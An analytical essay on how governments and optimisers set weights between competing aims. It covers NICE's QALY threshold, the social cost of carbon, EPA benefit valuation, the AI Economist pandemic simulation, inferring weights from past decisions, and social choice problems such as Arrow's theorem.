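An analysis in the BMJ in July 2026 estimated that the whole deal would divert about £45 billion from other NHS care by 2036 and cause 229,000 deaths unless the government provided more money. BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, notes that this death toll exceeds the 137,000 excess deaths in the pandemic from March 2020 to June 2022. Critics replied in *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* that the estimate gave no value to the extra medicines, the fall in their prices once patents expire, or exports and investment. They added that it assumed the NHS would cut care of average value, when it might cut its least useful services instead. They applied the same method to recent pay rises for resident doctors and got 110,000 to 130,000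 deaths.

The comparison with pay shows that counting only a policy's losses cannot establish whether the policy is worthwhile. It does not refute the estimate, since a pay rise can also take money from patient care.

The BMJ analysis assumed that the NHS averts one death for every £153,000 it spends at the margin, roughly a fiftieth of the American value of a statistical life. The NHS figure measures what a fixed budget can buy, while the American figure measures what people would pay to reduce their own risk. Substituting one for the other in an objective function would lead to very different decisions.

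### The social cost of carbon

To estimate the social cost of carbon, economists model the world with and without an extra ton of carbon dioxide and add up the difference in damage over the following centuries. They have to forecast population, economic growth and technology, and estimate how much harm warming does. They also need a discount rate, which sets how much less future harm counts than harm today. At 2 per cent, $1,000 of damage a hundred years from now counts as $138. At 3 per cent it counts as $52, and at 7 per cent as $1.15. Evidence about interest rates and growth can inform the choice of rate, but the choice also depends on how much people today owe to those not yet born.

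US agencies have used estimates of the harm from greenhouse gas emissions to assess proposed rules since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules* reports that the estimates, which a working group of federal agencies used to issue, have ranged from $42 to $190 a ton. A rule that cuts emissions for $100 a ton would pass at $190 but fail at $42. Whether to count harm outside the United States is also disputed. The first Trump administration left it out of its main estimates for a rule on power plants.

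President Trump disbanded the working group in January 2025. In May, Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies they would need to put a price on greenhouse gas emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Clark (2025) argued in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* that the uncertainties were too great and that dollar figures would mislead the public. The uncertainties he listed included the right discount rate and whether human emissions were changing the climate at all. Where a statute requires agencies to consider emissions, he told them to do the minimum and normally to count only domestic effects.

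### Cleaner air without a price

In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It made the change in a rule on gas turbines, which are mostly used to generate electricity. EPA wrote that its earlier practice had given the public a "false sense of precision", according to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026).

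The economic analysis that EPA (2026) published with the rule therefore reports savings to industry in dollars and changes in emissions in tons, and gives no dollar value for the effect on health. The rule tightens the limit on nitrogen oxides for some turbines and loosens it for large, efficient ones that run less than 45 per cent of the time. EPA estimates that the rule will save industry $34 million to $87 million overall for the period to 2032, at a discount rate of 3 per cent. It estimates that annual emissions would be 41 to 88 tons higher in 2027 than without the rule, and 15 to 296 tons lower in 2032.

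EPA's figures can still be used to calculate the price per ton that the looser limit implies. On EPA's lower assumption about how many efficient turbines companies will build, each year's new ones save their owners about $10.4 million over 30 years and emit 47 more tons of nitrogen oxides a year than the alternative. If future pollution is discounted at the same 3 per cent rate as the savings, the savings equal the harm when a ton does about $11,300 of damage. This ignores other effects, such as the carbon dioxide avoided by burning less gas. EPA could issue the rule without naming a price per ton, but whether the looser limit does more good than harm still depends on that price.

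An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering" the effect on health. The courts may not object. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, said the agency must consider both costs and benefits but no enforceable rule specifies how it must do so (law firm Bracewell, 2026).

Hubbell, who led the EPA team that built the agency's software for estimating these benefits, and Krupnick reject the argument from uncertainty. They point out that EPA had published ranges and confidence bounds for decades, and that expert panels had repeatedly supported its methods. They also object that EPA applied the argument only to benefits. Costs are uncertain too, partly because firms often find cheaper ways to comply than expected, but the turbine analysis discusses this uncertainty in six lines and still reports costs in dollars.

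### What the changes show about agreement

Many health economists thought the range that NICE used for more than twenty years was too high, while drug companies thought it was too low. It lasted partly because ministers had no power to change it, so its survival is weak evidence that people agreed with it. In the United States, the treatment of health benefits has changed with the party in power. EPA left important benefits out of several analyses under the first Trump administration, restored them under President Biden, and has now stopped assigning dollar values to some of them. The efficient turbines in EPA's analysis last 30 years, so the treatment of health benefits will change several times while they are in use.

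The two sides in the British dispute disagree about what the threshold represents. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues treat it as an estimate of how much health the NHS gives up, which researchers can get right or wrong. The government treats it as a decision about how much to spend on new medicines, for which voters can hold it to account. Both have a point, but a single threshold cannot show the estimate and the decision separately. If ministers want to pay extra to attract investment, they could keep the price of a QALY at the best estimate of what the NHS gives up and publish the extra payment as a separate item. Voters could then see how much health the government was trading for investment.

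Publishing the threshold at least gave people a definite figure to dispute. In September 2026 the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office to examine whether the deal was good value (Bone, 2026, *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal*). In November the pharmaceutical industry's trade body estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from higher thresholds (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*).

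### A pandemic policy for every weight

Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, show how far a recommended policy can move with the weight. They used the AI Economist, a system that trains software to make policy in a simulated economy, to design a response to COVID-19. In the simulation, each US state and the District of Columbia chooses how strict its restrictions are, and the federal government chooses daily payments to residents of between $0 and $55 per person. Each government tries to maximise

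*F* = *αH* + (1 − *α*)*E*

where *H* is an index of health based on deaths, *E* is an index of economic output, and *α* is the weight on health. Trott and colleagues scaled the indices so that the loosest possible restrictions give *H* = 0 and *E* = 1, and the strictest give *H* = 1 and *E* = 0.

For their main results, the researchers inferred each government's values from its past decisions by giving it the weight that made its actual policy look best. The software recommended stricter initial rules than governments had used and relaxed them sooner. In the simulation, this produced fewer deaths but higher average unemployment, and the federal score rose by 4.7 per cent. Simulated federal payments came to about $35 billion, compared with $630 billion in reality.

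The researchers then quadrupled the federal government's weight on health relative to the economy. If *α* had been 0.5, for example, it would have become 0.8. The recommended payments rose about 125-fold, to $4.4 trillion. These payments soften the economic loss from restrictions, which leads states to adopt stricter ones. A federal government that puts enough weight on health is willing to borrow enormous sums to get that result.

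Trott and colleagues also tested whether errors in the model would undermine their results. They changed how strongly infections and unemployment responded to restrictions, and the software's policies still beat the real ones in most cases. This suggests that the results can withstand some factual errors, but it does not help a government choose *α*. A government also could not safely adopt the software's policies, because the simulation has only one variant of the virus and assumes that nobody catches it twice. The researchers call their work descriptive and do not recommend a weight.

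The weight would also be hard to debate in public. An *α* of 0.8 has no meaning without the scales of the two indices, which depend on the strictest and loosest policies in the simulation. Citizens could more easily discuss the deaths and unemployment that each weight would produce.

### Arguments about putting a number on it

The main practical advantage of explicit numbers is consistency. If one agency requires safety measures that cost $50 million per death averted, while another rejects measures that cost $2 million, shifting $50 million from the first set of measures to the second would prevent 25 deaths and allow one. Without a common figure, the agencies might not notice the discrepancy.

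Explicit numbers also make decisions easier to question and revise. In *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice*, Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras (2026) argue that regulators often balance health against economic cost out of public view. Once the reasons are lost, changing a rule means weighing everything again, which favours well-funded groups that can press for a review. If the weights were on record, an agency could recalculate when a pollutant proved more harmful than expected or when public priorities changed.

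Critics answer that a single figure can make a guess look like a measurement. Publishing a range is usually a better remedy than withholding the figure, because many decisions would be the same across the whole range. EPA announced in 2024 that its limit on fine particles would bring up to $77 in benefits for every dollar of cost. Even if that figure were ten times too high, the benefits would far exceed the costs. For a rule that costs $100 million and prevents between five and fifteen deaths, the range would show that the analysis cannot settle whether the benefits exceed the costs.

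A harder problem is that the total leaves out effects without a price. Analysts can list them beside it, but a minister may read only the total. Analysts can also calculate how large an unpriced effect would have to be to change the result, as with the $11,300 a ton for turbines. This helps when someone can judge whether the answer is plausible, but less so for values that some people believe have no exchange rate with money.

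A favourable total can also hide who is harmed. Hofweber and colleagues cite "Cancer Alley" in Louisiana, where poorer communities live with heavy carcinogenic pollution despite many attempts at regulation. A national total could be positive even if one town's air got worse. A government could limit the pollution that any community has to breathe, but that constraint would have a shadow price too.

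Publishing a price also changes how sellers behave. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues warn that companies that would have supplied a medicine for less may raise its price to the new NICE threshold. The NHS would then pay more for the same health benefit. NICE could keep its threshold secret to prevent this, but patients and Parliament could then no longer examine it.

NICE's committees can use their judgement within a £10,000 range, but an optimiser needs a single number for each run. Its operators can run it at both ends of an official range. If both runs produce the same plan, the operators do not need a more exact weight. If the plans differ as much as $35 billion and $4.4 trillion, elected officials should choose between them.

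## Finding the weights by asking officials or studying their decisions

NICE publishes what it will normally pay for a year of healthy life, but few other trade-offs in government have an official rate. Finance ministries and central banks constantly balance one aim against another, usually without stating how much of one they would give up for the other. An analyst who needs these weights for an objective function can ask the officials or work out which weights would explain their past decisions.

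### Ragnar Frisch's interviews

The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, who shared the first Nobel prize in economics, wanted governments to choose economic policy by maximising a "preference function", his term for an objective function. Before him, the Dutch economists C. J. van Eijk and J. Sandee had published an attempt to calculate an optimal economic policy in 1959. Frisch described his method in a lecture in the early 1970s, *Cooperation between Politicians and Econometricians on the Formalization of Political Preferences*. According to the transcript from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he had developed it partly through conversations with politicians, including Nehru in India and Nasser in Egypt.

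First, an economist would draft a function from general knowledge of a party's politics and refine it by interviewing the party's leaders. Second, a computer would find the economic plan that scored highest on that function. If the party's leaders disliked the plan, the economist would adjust the function and try again, until the leaders either approved or accepted that they could not have everything. Third, once each party had its own function, parliament would negotiate a compromise between them. Frisch called voting on measures one by one "prehistoric" and thought parliament should spend most of its time on this negotiation.

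In the interviews, the economist offers the politician a choice between two packages, each with two outcomes, then changes one number at a time until the politician has no preference between them. The table below uses the ranges for unemployment and economic growth from an interview Frisch held in 1970, but the answers are invented.

| Question | Left package | Right package | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
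| 1 | 10,000 unemployed, 2% growth | 23,000 unemployed, 6% growth | Left |
| 2 | 23,000 unemployed, 2% growth | 23,000 unemployed, 6% growth | Right |
| 3 | 16,500 unemployed, 2% growth | 23,000 unemployed, 6% growth | Left |
| 4 | 19,750 unemployed, 2% growth | 23,000 unemployed, 6% growth | Right |
| 5 | 18,125 unemployed, 2% growth | 23,000 unemployed, 6% growth | No preference |

This politician thinks 4,875 fewer unemployed people would make up for losing four percentage points of growth, so one point is worth about 1,200 fewer unemployed. After the second question, each answer halves the remaining range, so the interview can be short. Frisch noticed that people take longer to answer as they approach the point of indifference, and suggested timing them with a stopwatch.

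Politicians had to treat the packages as gifts from Santa Claus, without asking which policies would produce them. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Frisch explained that this was necessary because politicians do not know econometrics. They could say what they wanted, and the economist would use a model to work out what was possible.

In 1970, Frisch interviewed a senior civil servant in Norway's finance ministry. The man listed 17 concerns, and the interview covered five of them: unemployment, growth, regional inequality, consumer prices and the trade balance. His answers were fairly consistent. His comparisons of growth with unemployment and of growth with regional inequality together implied an exchange rate of about 0.72 between unemployment and regional inequality, and a direct comparison of those two gave 0.675.

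However, one result looked absurd, because the civil servant would apparently have given up a full percentage point of growth to improve the trade balance by only 123 million kroner. Frisch thought this was because the questions had described a very large trade deficit, which alarmed the civil servant. Frisch had assumed that each weight stayed constant, although he knew this was unrealistic over such wide ranges. A weight from an interview may therefore be valid only near the situation the interviewer described. An optimiser that applied this weight when trade was nearly in balance would give up growth for an improvement that the civil servant might hardly have cared about.

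The experiment shows that an official can give coherent answers to such questions. It is weaker evidence of how he would decide in office because, as Frisch acknowledged, people do not always act as they say they would. It also recorded the preferences of one unelected official, whereas Frisch's plan depended on politicians and ultimately on parliament.

### Should a central bank state its λ?

Central banks might seem ideal candidates for Frisch's approach, because economists already have a simple formula for what they are trying to do. In this formula, a bank tries to minimise a loss,

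*L* = (inflation gap)² + *λ*(output gap)²

The inflation gap is the difference between inflation and the bank's target. The output gap is the percentage difference between what the economy produces and what it can sustain. *λ* is the weight on the output gap. Because the formula squares both gaps, a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

Suppose inflation is too high and a bank has two options. Raising interest rates sharply would leave inflation 1 point above target and output 3 per cent too low, for a loss of 1 + 9*λ*. Raising them gently would leave inflation 2 points above target and output 1 per cent too low, for a loss of 4 + *λ*. The two losses are equal when *λ* is 0.375, so the bank should raise rates sharply if its *λ* is lower than that and gently if it is higher.

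The economist Lars Svensson argued in 2002 that central banks should publish their objective function, because announcing an inflation target does not fully explain what a bank is trying to do. Mishkin disagreed in *Can Central Bank Transparency Go Too Far?* (2004). As research director of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in the 1990s, he had sat in on meetings of the committee that sets US interest rates. In his experience, members did not think in terms of objective functions and would struggle to describe their own. He thought even brilliant monetary economists would have trouble choosing a *λ*. Questions like Frisch's might reveal one, but Mishkin expected members to find hypothetical choices difficult, and said he would too.

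Committees would also find it hard to agree on *λ*, and they would have to keep reopening the question as members changed or changed their minds. Mishkin was also unsure who should decide. If a committee chose *λ*, unelected officials would be setting their own goals, but he thought politicians would find the choice even harder.

A committee, like a panel of housing officers, can avoid many of these difficulties by deciding one case at a time. In the example above, a member who would set *λ* at 0.5 and another who would set it at 2 both prefer the gentle option. They would have to agree on a number only if software set interest rates by minimising *L*.

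Mishkin's other objections concern publication. If a bank announced that it cared about output, firms and workers might raise prices and wages, expecting it to tolerate the resulting inflation. The bank could end up with higher inflation and no steadier output. It would also have to publish estimates of how much output the economy can sustain, which are often badly wrong. American policymakers did not recognise until the 1980s that sustainable growth had slowed markedly after 1973.

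Yet Mishkin also criticised central bankers for hiding their concern about output, which he called their "dirty little secret". He preferred what Brazil's central bank did in January 2003, after a fall in the currency had pushed inflation far above target. The bank raised its target for the year from 4 to 8.5 per cent and explained why in an open letter. It expected a target of 6.5 per cent to shrink the economy by 1.6 per cent, and a target of 4 per cent to shrink it by 7.3 per cent. The public could see which targets the bank had rejected and their expected effect on output, although the bank had not published a *λ*.

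According to Cukierman's *The Limits of Transparency* (2007), no central bank had clearly stated its objective function or the relative weight it placed on output.

### Working backwards from a decision

Inverse optimisation reverses the usual process of starting with weights and finding the best decision. It starts with a decision, assumes that it was the best one available, and finds the weights that would make it so. Trott and colleagues used this method to find weights for the governments in their pandemic simulation.

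Suppose an office gives a grant that benefits a poor household by 100, when the same money would have benefited a richer household by 150. If *w* is the weight on the poor household's gain and the weight on the richer household's gain is 1, the decision makes sense only if

100*w* ≥ 150

so *w* is at least 1.5. It could be 1.6 or 50. A second decision can narrow the range. If the office helps a richer household that would gain 300 instead of a poor one that would gain 100, *w* is at most 3.

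Real decisions often contradict one another. If the office later helps a richer household that would gain 120 instead of a poor one that would gain 100, *w* can be at most 1.2, and no single weight explains all three decisions. Researchers therefore usually allow for some random error and look for the weights that fit the decisions best.

The estimated weight also depends on what the formula includes. We can apply the central bank formula to Brazil's choice by treating a fall in GDP as the output gap, measuring inflation against the original 4 per cent target, and assuming that the 8.5 per cent target would cost no output. The loss is then 4.5², or 20.25, for the 8.5 per cent target and 2.5² + 1.6²*λ* for a 6.5 per cent target. Since the bank chose the higher target, *λ* must be at least 5.5. If that target would have left output 1 per cent too low, *λ* must be at least 9. But the bank may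 have cared less about output than either figure suggests, and chosen 8.5 per cent because it doubted that anyone would believe a target of 6.5 per cent. The formula has no term for credibility, so when we use it to calculate *λ*, we attribute the whole decision to concern about output.

### What Dutch parties' tax plans imply

CPB, a government research institute, has analysed the parties' programmes before each Dutch election since 1986. The major parties send it detailed plans for taxes and benefits. Coalition agreements draw on the programmes, and 92 per cent of the measures in the agreement for 2012 to 2017 had appeared in them.

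*Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) used the plans of four parties in the 2002 election to calculate how much each party valued an extra euro for people at different incomes. It combined the plans with data on 29,229 employees and CPB's estimates of how taxes affect work.

The method compares what a tax takes from people with what the government gains. Suppose a small tax rise on one income group would cost its members €100 but bring the government only €80, because they would work less. If a party considers the present tax exactly right, it must value €100 in that group's hands as much as €80 of public money, which is a weight of 0.8. The weight is zero if the tax rise would collect nothing, and negative if it would lose revenue, because the party is then rejecting a tax cut that would leave the group better off and collect more money.

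Predictably, all four parties gave more weight to the poor than to the rich, and the two left-wing parties gave the poor more weight than the two right-wing parties did. But every party gave its highest weight to people on middle incomes, above the working poor. The existing tax system gave slightly negative weights to people with the highest incomes, and the left-wing parties' plans made these weights more negative.

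The parties also differed much less than their rhetoric suggested. Jacobs and colleagues measured how far each party's plan moved the weights from those implied by the existing system, relative to how much the existing weights varied across incomes. The change was 2 to 3 per cent for the Labour party and the conservative-liberals, 5 per cent for the Christian democrats and 14 per cent for the Socialist party.

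The high weight on middle incomes persisted when the researchers assumed that people respond 50 per cent more or less strongly to taxes, and when they analysed different types of household separately. The negative weight on top incomes disappeared when they assumed weaker responses. A party that believed high earners would keep working could therefore propose the same top rate without placing a negative value on their welfare.

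Jacobs and colleagues call their results "political weights" because a party's plan also reflects its wish to win votes and join a coalition. Parties compete for the many voters with middle incomes, and they may stay close to existing policy because they expect to govern with rivals. A party could therefore care most about the poor and still propose a tax plan that implies otherwise.

### What a Mexican anti-poverty programme valued

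In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, which paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20, if their children attended school or family members saw a doctor regularly. Within poor villages, a score based on household characteristics determined who had priority. The score strongly favoured indigenous households.

Policymakers might favour a group because they value its welfare more, or because it would benefit more from the money. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) set out to separate these reasons in *What Do Policies Value?*, which was possible because PROGRESA began with a large experiment. Of 506 villages, 320 randomly chosen ones entered the programme in 1998, and the other 186 had to wait until 2000.

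First, the researchers compared the two groups of villages to estimate the programme's effects on three outcomes and how these effects varied between households. On average, the programme raised household consumption by about 16 per cent and reduced young children's sickness, but barely changed how many days of school older children missed. Consumption rose more in Indigenous households than in others.

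The second step was to find the weights that best explained how the score had ranked 7,767 households. In the model, the value of helping household *i* is

*S*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ(*a* + *b*₁*C*ᵢ + *b*₂*H*ᵢ + *b*₃*E*ᵢ)

where *C*ᵢ, *H*ᵢ and *E*ᵢ are the programme's effects on the household's consumption, child health and schooling, the *b*s are the weights on those effects, and *a* is the value of giving the household money whatever it does with it. *w*ᵢ is the weight on the household itself, which can depend on its income, its size, and the age, education and indigenous status of its head.

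To separate *w* from the rest, Björkegren and colleagues needed characteristics that change how much a household benefits but not how much the programme values that household. They assumed that the detailed mix of ages and sexes in a household met this condition. For example, the number of women aged 20 to 34 might affect what a household does with the money, but the government had no obvious reason to care more about a household with two such women than about one with a single such woman.

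The table shows how being indigenous affected a household's priority and weight. The figures are on a logarithmic scale, where zero means no difference from other households.

| | Effect of being indigenous |
|---|---|
| Priority under the 1999 score | +0.61 |
| Weight implied by the 1999 score | −0.17 |
| Weight implied by the revised score of 2003 | +0.06 |
| Median weight among residents surveyed in 2023 | +0.07 |

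Indigenous households had high priority, but they benefited so much that a programme that gave everyone's welfare equal weight would have favoured them even more. The 1999 score therefore implies a lower weight on their welfare than on that of other households. The 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents found that they would give indigenous households slightly more weight than others, and that they put more weight on children's health than the programme appeared to.

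The negative weight on indigenous households is less certain than the general finding. When the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or used only whether each household was eligible instead of its full ranking, the weight became positive, though still much smaller than the households' priority would suggest. The larger benefit to indigenous households therefore explains much of their priority, but the evidence does not establish that the programme valued them less.

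Björkegren and colleagues also calculated which households the programme would have chosen with other goals. With schooling as the only goal, it would have favoured smaller and richer families, and children would have missed an average of 0.146 days of school a month instead of 0.169. With consumption as the only goal, it would have given even more priority to poor and indigenous households. Politicians might find these results easier to discuss than a list of weights, because they can see who would gain and by how much.

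### Whether the inferred weights are anyone's values

Inverse optimisation assumes that decision-makers knew the effects of their options. Suppose the official who gave the grant to the poor household expected it to gain 200, but it gained only 100. Her decision then implies only that *w* was at least 0.75 for her, so she may have valued the two households equally. An analyst who used the true gain would conclude that she favoured the poor by at least 50 per cent.

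PROGRESA's designers faced a more severe version of this problem. They classified households as poor or not by income, then built the score from the characteristics that best predicted this classification. The score included no estimate of how much a household would benefit. The implied weight on indigenous households is therefore largely a by-product of predicting poverty, and perhaps nobody in the government considered it. Björkegren and colleagues accept that policymakers may have had different beliefs about the programme's effects, and suggest that policymakers could use the results to correct the policy.

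Some inferred weights come from administrative details. The Socialist party's 2002 plan withdrew a child subsidy completely at an income of €90,000, so the method indicates that the party cared much more about families just below that income than about families just above it. More likely, the subsidy had to stop somewhere. Politicians may also misunderstand their own plans, for instance by confusing the tax on an extra euro with the average tax on a whole income. Jacobs and colleagues concede that if such mistakes are important, their method no longer shows what parties want.

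Bargaining can produce weights that nobody supports. If one coalition partner thinks a poor household's gain should count the same as a richer household's, and the other thinks it should count four times as much, they might agree on a budget that implies a weight of two. An analyst studying that budget would then infer a weight that both partners reject.

One possible check is whether the weights stay the same over time. *An Exercise in Welfare Economics (II)* considers this when comparing ways to reconstruct the preferences behind a policy. Wildly changing weights would be hard to interpret as settled values, but stable weights may only mean that a policy is hard to change. Dutch tax rates on an extra euro of income barely moved between 2001 and 2011, though the country had five general elections and six governments, which probably did not all hold the same values.

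Inferred weights are more useful for checking what officials intend than as inputs to an objective function. Björkegren and colleagues' method also works on a proposed policy if someone can estimate its effects. Once the trial results were in, Mexican officials could have asked whether they meant to value an indigenous household's gain less than another household's. If they did not, they had a reason to change the score. If they had instead put the inferred weight into an optimiser, this would have turned a side effect of the old score into a goal.

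## Whether people who disagree can share one objective

Frisch wanted parliament to negotiate a single preference function from those of the different parties. There are three obstacles to this. People rank outcomes differently, and there may be no good rule for combining their rankings. Some values may have no common scale, in which case even one person could not assign them relative weights. And politicians sometimes reach agreement only because they leave the weights unstated.

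### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three parties on a council are choosing among housing plans A, B and C. One ranks them ABC, another BCA and the third CAB. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The French mathematician Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. No objective function can reproduce it, because the function would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure could do better than majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that he wanted a procedure to meet:

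- it works whatever rankings people hold
- it always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle
- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking
- no single person's preferences always prevail
- the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. An objective function always ranks the options, so any procedure that turns citizens' rankings into an objective function must break at least one of the other four.

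The last condition is the most disputed. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its position in each person's ranking, violates it. Suppose one voter ranks four options ABCD and two others rank them BACD, with four points for first place and one for last. B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom of her list, A wins by 10 to 9, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. Voters can therefore gain by misreporting their rankings, an objection to which Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was intended for honest people.

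### One weight and the party in the middle

Arrow's theorem covers every possible combination of rankings, but governments often face easier ones. Suppose three parties must choose *α*, the weight on health in a pandemic formula. Their favourite values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and each party likes a value less the further it lies from its favourite in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The value 0.5 beats any higher value because the parties at 0.3 and 0.5 vote for it, and any lower value because the parties at 0.5 and 0.8 do.

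Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, the median voter's favourite beats every alternative in a majority vote. The voters do not have to share any values, as long as they all see the options as lying along the same line. Discussion may help them see the options this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from 2013 that it sometimes does.

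A committee of central bankers who each knew their own *λ* could settle on a number by such a vote, even if they agreed on little else. The more serious of Mishkin's objections is therefore that members might not know their own *λ*. However, the vote ignores how strongly people feel. If the party at 0.8 moved to 1, the result would still be 0.5.

### Two weights and three parties

The median result usually fails once there are two weights to choose. Suppose a council scores housing applicants on need, waiting time and local connection, and has to divide 100 points of weight among them, so that any two weights determine the third. The council has a Need party, a Waiting party and a Local party. Each party's favourite division gives 60 points to the criterion it is named after and 20 to each of the other two.

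Each party's dissatisfaction can be measured as the sum of the squared differences between each weight and the weight that party prefers.

| Formula (need / waiting / local) | Need party | Waiting party | Local party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33⅓ / 33⅓ / 33⅓ | 1,067 | 1,067 | 1,067 | 3,200 |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 800 | 800 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| 20 / 50 / 30 | 2,600 | 200 | 1,800 | 4,600 |
| 30 / 20 / 50 | 1,800 | 2,600 | 200 | 4,600 |
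| 45 / 45 / 10 | 950 | 950 | 3,750 | 5,650 |

The Need and Waiting parties can outvote the Local party and replace the even split with 40/40/20, though the even split looks like a natural compromise. The Waiting and Local parties both prefer 20/50/30 to 40/40/20, and the Need and Local parties both prefer 30/20/50 to 20/50/30. The Need and Waiting parties would then vote to return to 40/40/20, and the cycle could start again. Those two parties would also vote for 45/45/10 over 30/20/50. If the council stopped at 45/45/10, three majority votes would have taken it from 40/40/20 to a formula that all three parties like less.

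McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that with several dimensions such cycles generally include virtually every option. McKelvey points out that whoever controls the order of the votes can then lead a majority to almost any result, even one that everybody thinks is worse than some other option. But according to *Spatial Models, Cognitive Metrics, and Majority Rule Equilibria* (2009), a stable majority choice can exist in any number of dimensions if people judge the distance between policies by adding up the absolute differences on each dimension.

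Real legislatures are more stable than this. Shepsle and Weingast (1981), in *Structure-induced equilibrium and legislative choice*, attribute their stability to rules that restrict what members can vote on. Stability also depends on how opinion is spread. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, consider the smallest ball that touches every plane dividing the voters in half. When the ball is small, opinion is nearly balanced around a centre, and the person who sets the agenda cannot move the result far from that centre.

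An obvious restriction is to vote on one weight at a time. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi note in *Voting on multiple issues* (2019) that this produces the median on each issue, but the result depends on how the issues are defined. Suppose the council votes on the weight for need, then on the weight for waiting time, and gives the remaining points to local connection. If each party backs its favourite figures, the medians are 20 and 20, so local connection gets 60 points, as the Local party wanted. If the council had instead given the remaining points to need, the Need party would have won.

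A government cannot ask people for their favourite weights and take the average, because anyone can pull the average towards their own view by exaggerating. Gershkov and colleagues show that majority voting can come close to the average of what people want if the issues put to the vote are well chosen. In one version of their model, with very many voters, it achieves at least 88 per cent of the highest possible welfare. The US Congress changed the issues it voted on in 1974, when it stopped building up its budget one programme at a time and began to vote on total spending first.

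Another option is to require a large majority to change the weights. Gershkov and colleagues cite a result by Caplin and Nalebuff that, once a large population has adopted its average position, no alternative can win 64 per cent support, provided that people's views cluster in a regular way. A 64 per cent threshold would not help the three parties, since any two of them make up 67 per cent and could still change the weights.

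### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Arrow's procedures use only rankings. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999), a Nobel lecture, explains how economists came to use only rankings. Earlier economists had added up people's gains and losses. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins persuaded many of his colleagues that comparing one person's gains or losses with another's had no scientific basis, because "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind".

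Sen replied to Arrow by restoring comparisons of welfare between people. If the figures in the table measured real losses of welfare on a common scale, the council could choose the formula with the lowest total, which is the even split, and the cycle would no longer matter. Sen showed that knowing how strongly each person feels is not enough, because those strengths must also be comparable between people.

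Governments often make such comparisons. NICE counts a year of healthy life as one QALY whoever gains it, without asking how much the patient would enjoy the year. This avoids having to measure anyone's feelings, but officials must decide which aspects of welfare count, and they may leave out something that matters.

A government with comparable measures of each person's welfare must still decide how to combine them. Sen objects to maximising the total, because someone who enjoyed income less because of a disability would then receive less income than other people. The government could instead make the worst-off person as well off as possible. Comparable measures allow rules like these, which Arrow's result would otherwise exclude, but people who disagreed about the weights may also disagree about the measures and the rule for combining them.

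### Values without a common scale

So far each party has known which weights it prefers. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other, nor are they equally good. For example, a council may be unable to say whether a new clinic is worth more than the old woodland it would replace. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly better clinic, with one more consulting room, would be worth more than the woodland. So if the council still cannot say whether the better clinic is worth more, the original clinic and the woodland were not equal.

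The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that people can compare such options and find them "on a par", which is different from "better", "worse" or "equal". Others suspect that the word "better" is merely vague. All these accounts pose a problem for an objective function, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

A range of weights comes closer to what Raz describes. In the earlier housing example, the family of four scored higher when the weight on years waited was 0.4, and the single man scored higher when it was 0.5. A council that accepts every weight in that range cannot rank them. If the man had waited one month longer, he would still score lower than the family at 0.4 and higher at 0.5, so the extra month would not change that. The range identifies such cases, but the council needs another way to decide them, such as a lottery or an official's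 judgement.

Arrow's theorem might also apply to a single official. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work that replaces the theorem's voters with values. If need, waiting time and local connection each provide only a ranking of the plans, an official trying to combine the three rankings may face the same impossibility as the council. The philosopher Susan Hurley replied that a moral value's ranking of given options is fixed, unlike a voter's, so a procedure for weighing values does not have to handle every possible set of rankings.

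Governments cannot avoid trade-offs, and people often reply that every binding budget already sets an implicit exchange rate between values. But the need for trade-offs does not establish that the values share a scale. Councillors can choose the clinic without having any exchange rate in mind, and a series of such choices may imply rates that contradict one another.

### Taboo trade-offs

Even when people can state an exchange rate, they may object to anyone doing so. In an experiment published by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in 2000, participants judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying for a million-dollar operation to save a boy's life and spending the money on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even if he then saved the boy. But they thought better of him for taking his time when he had to choose which of two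 boys to save.

This suggests that how a trade-off is described matters. NICE's manual justifies its limit by the health that other patients would lose, which presents the choice as one between patients rather than between a patient and money.

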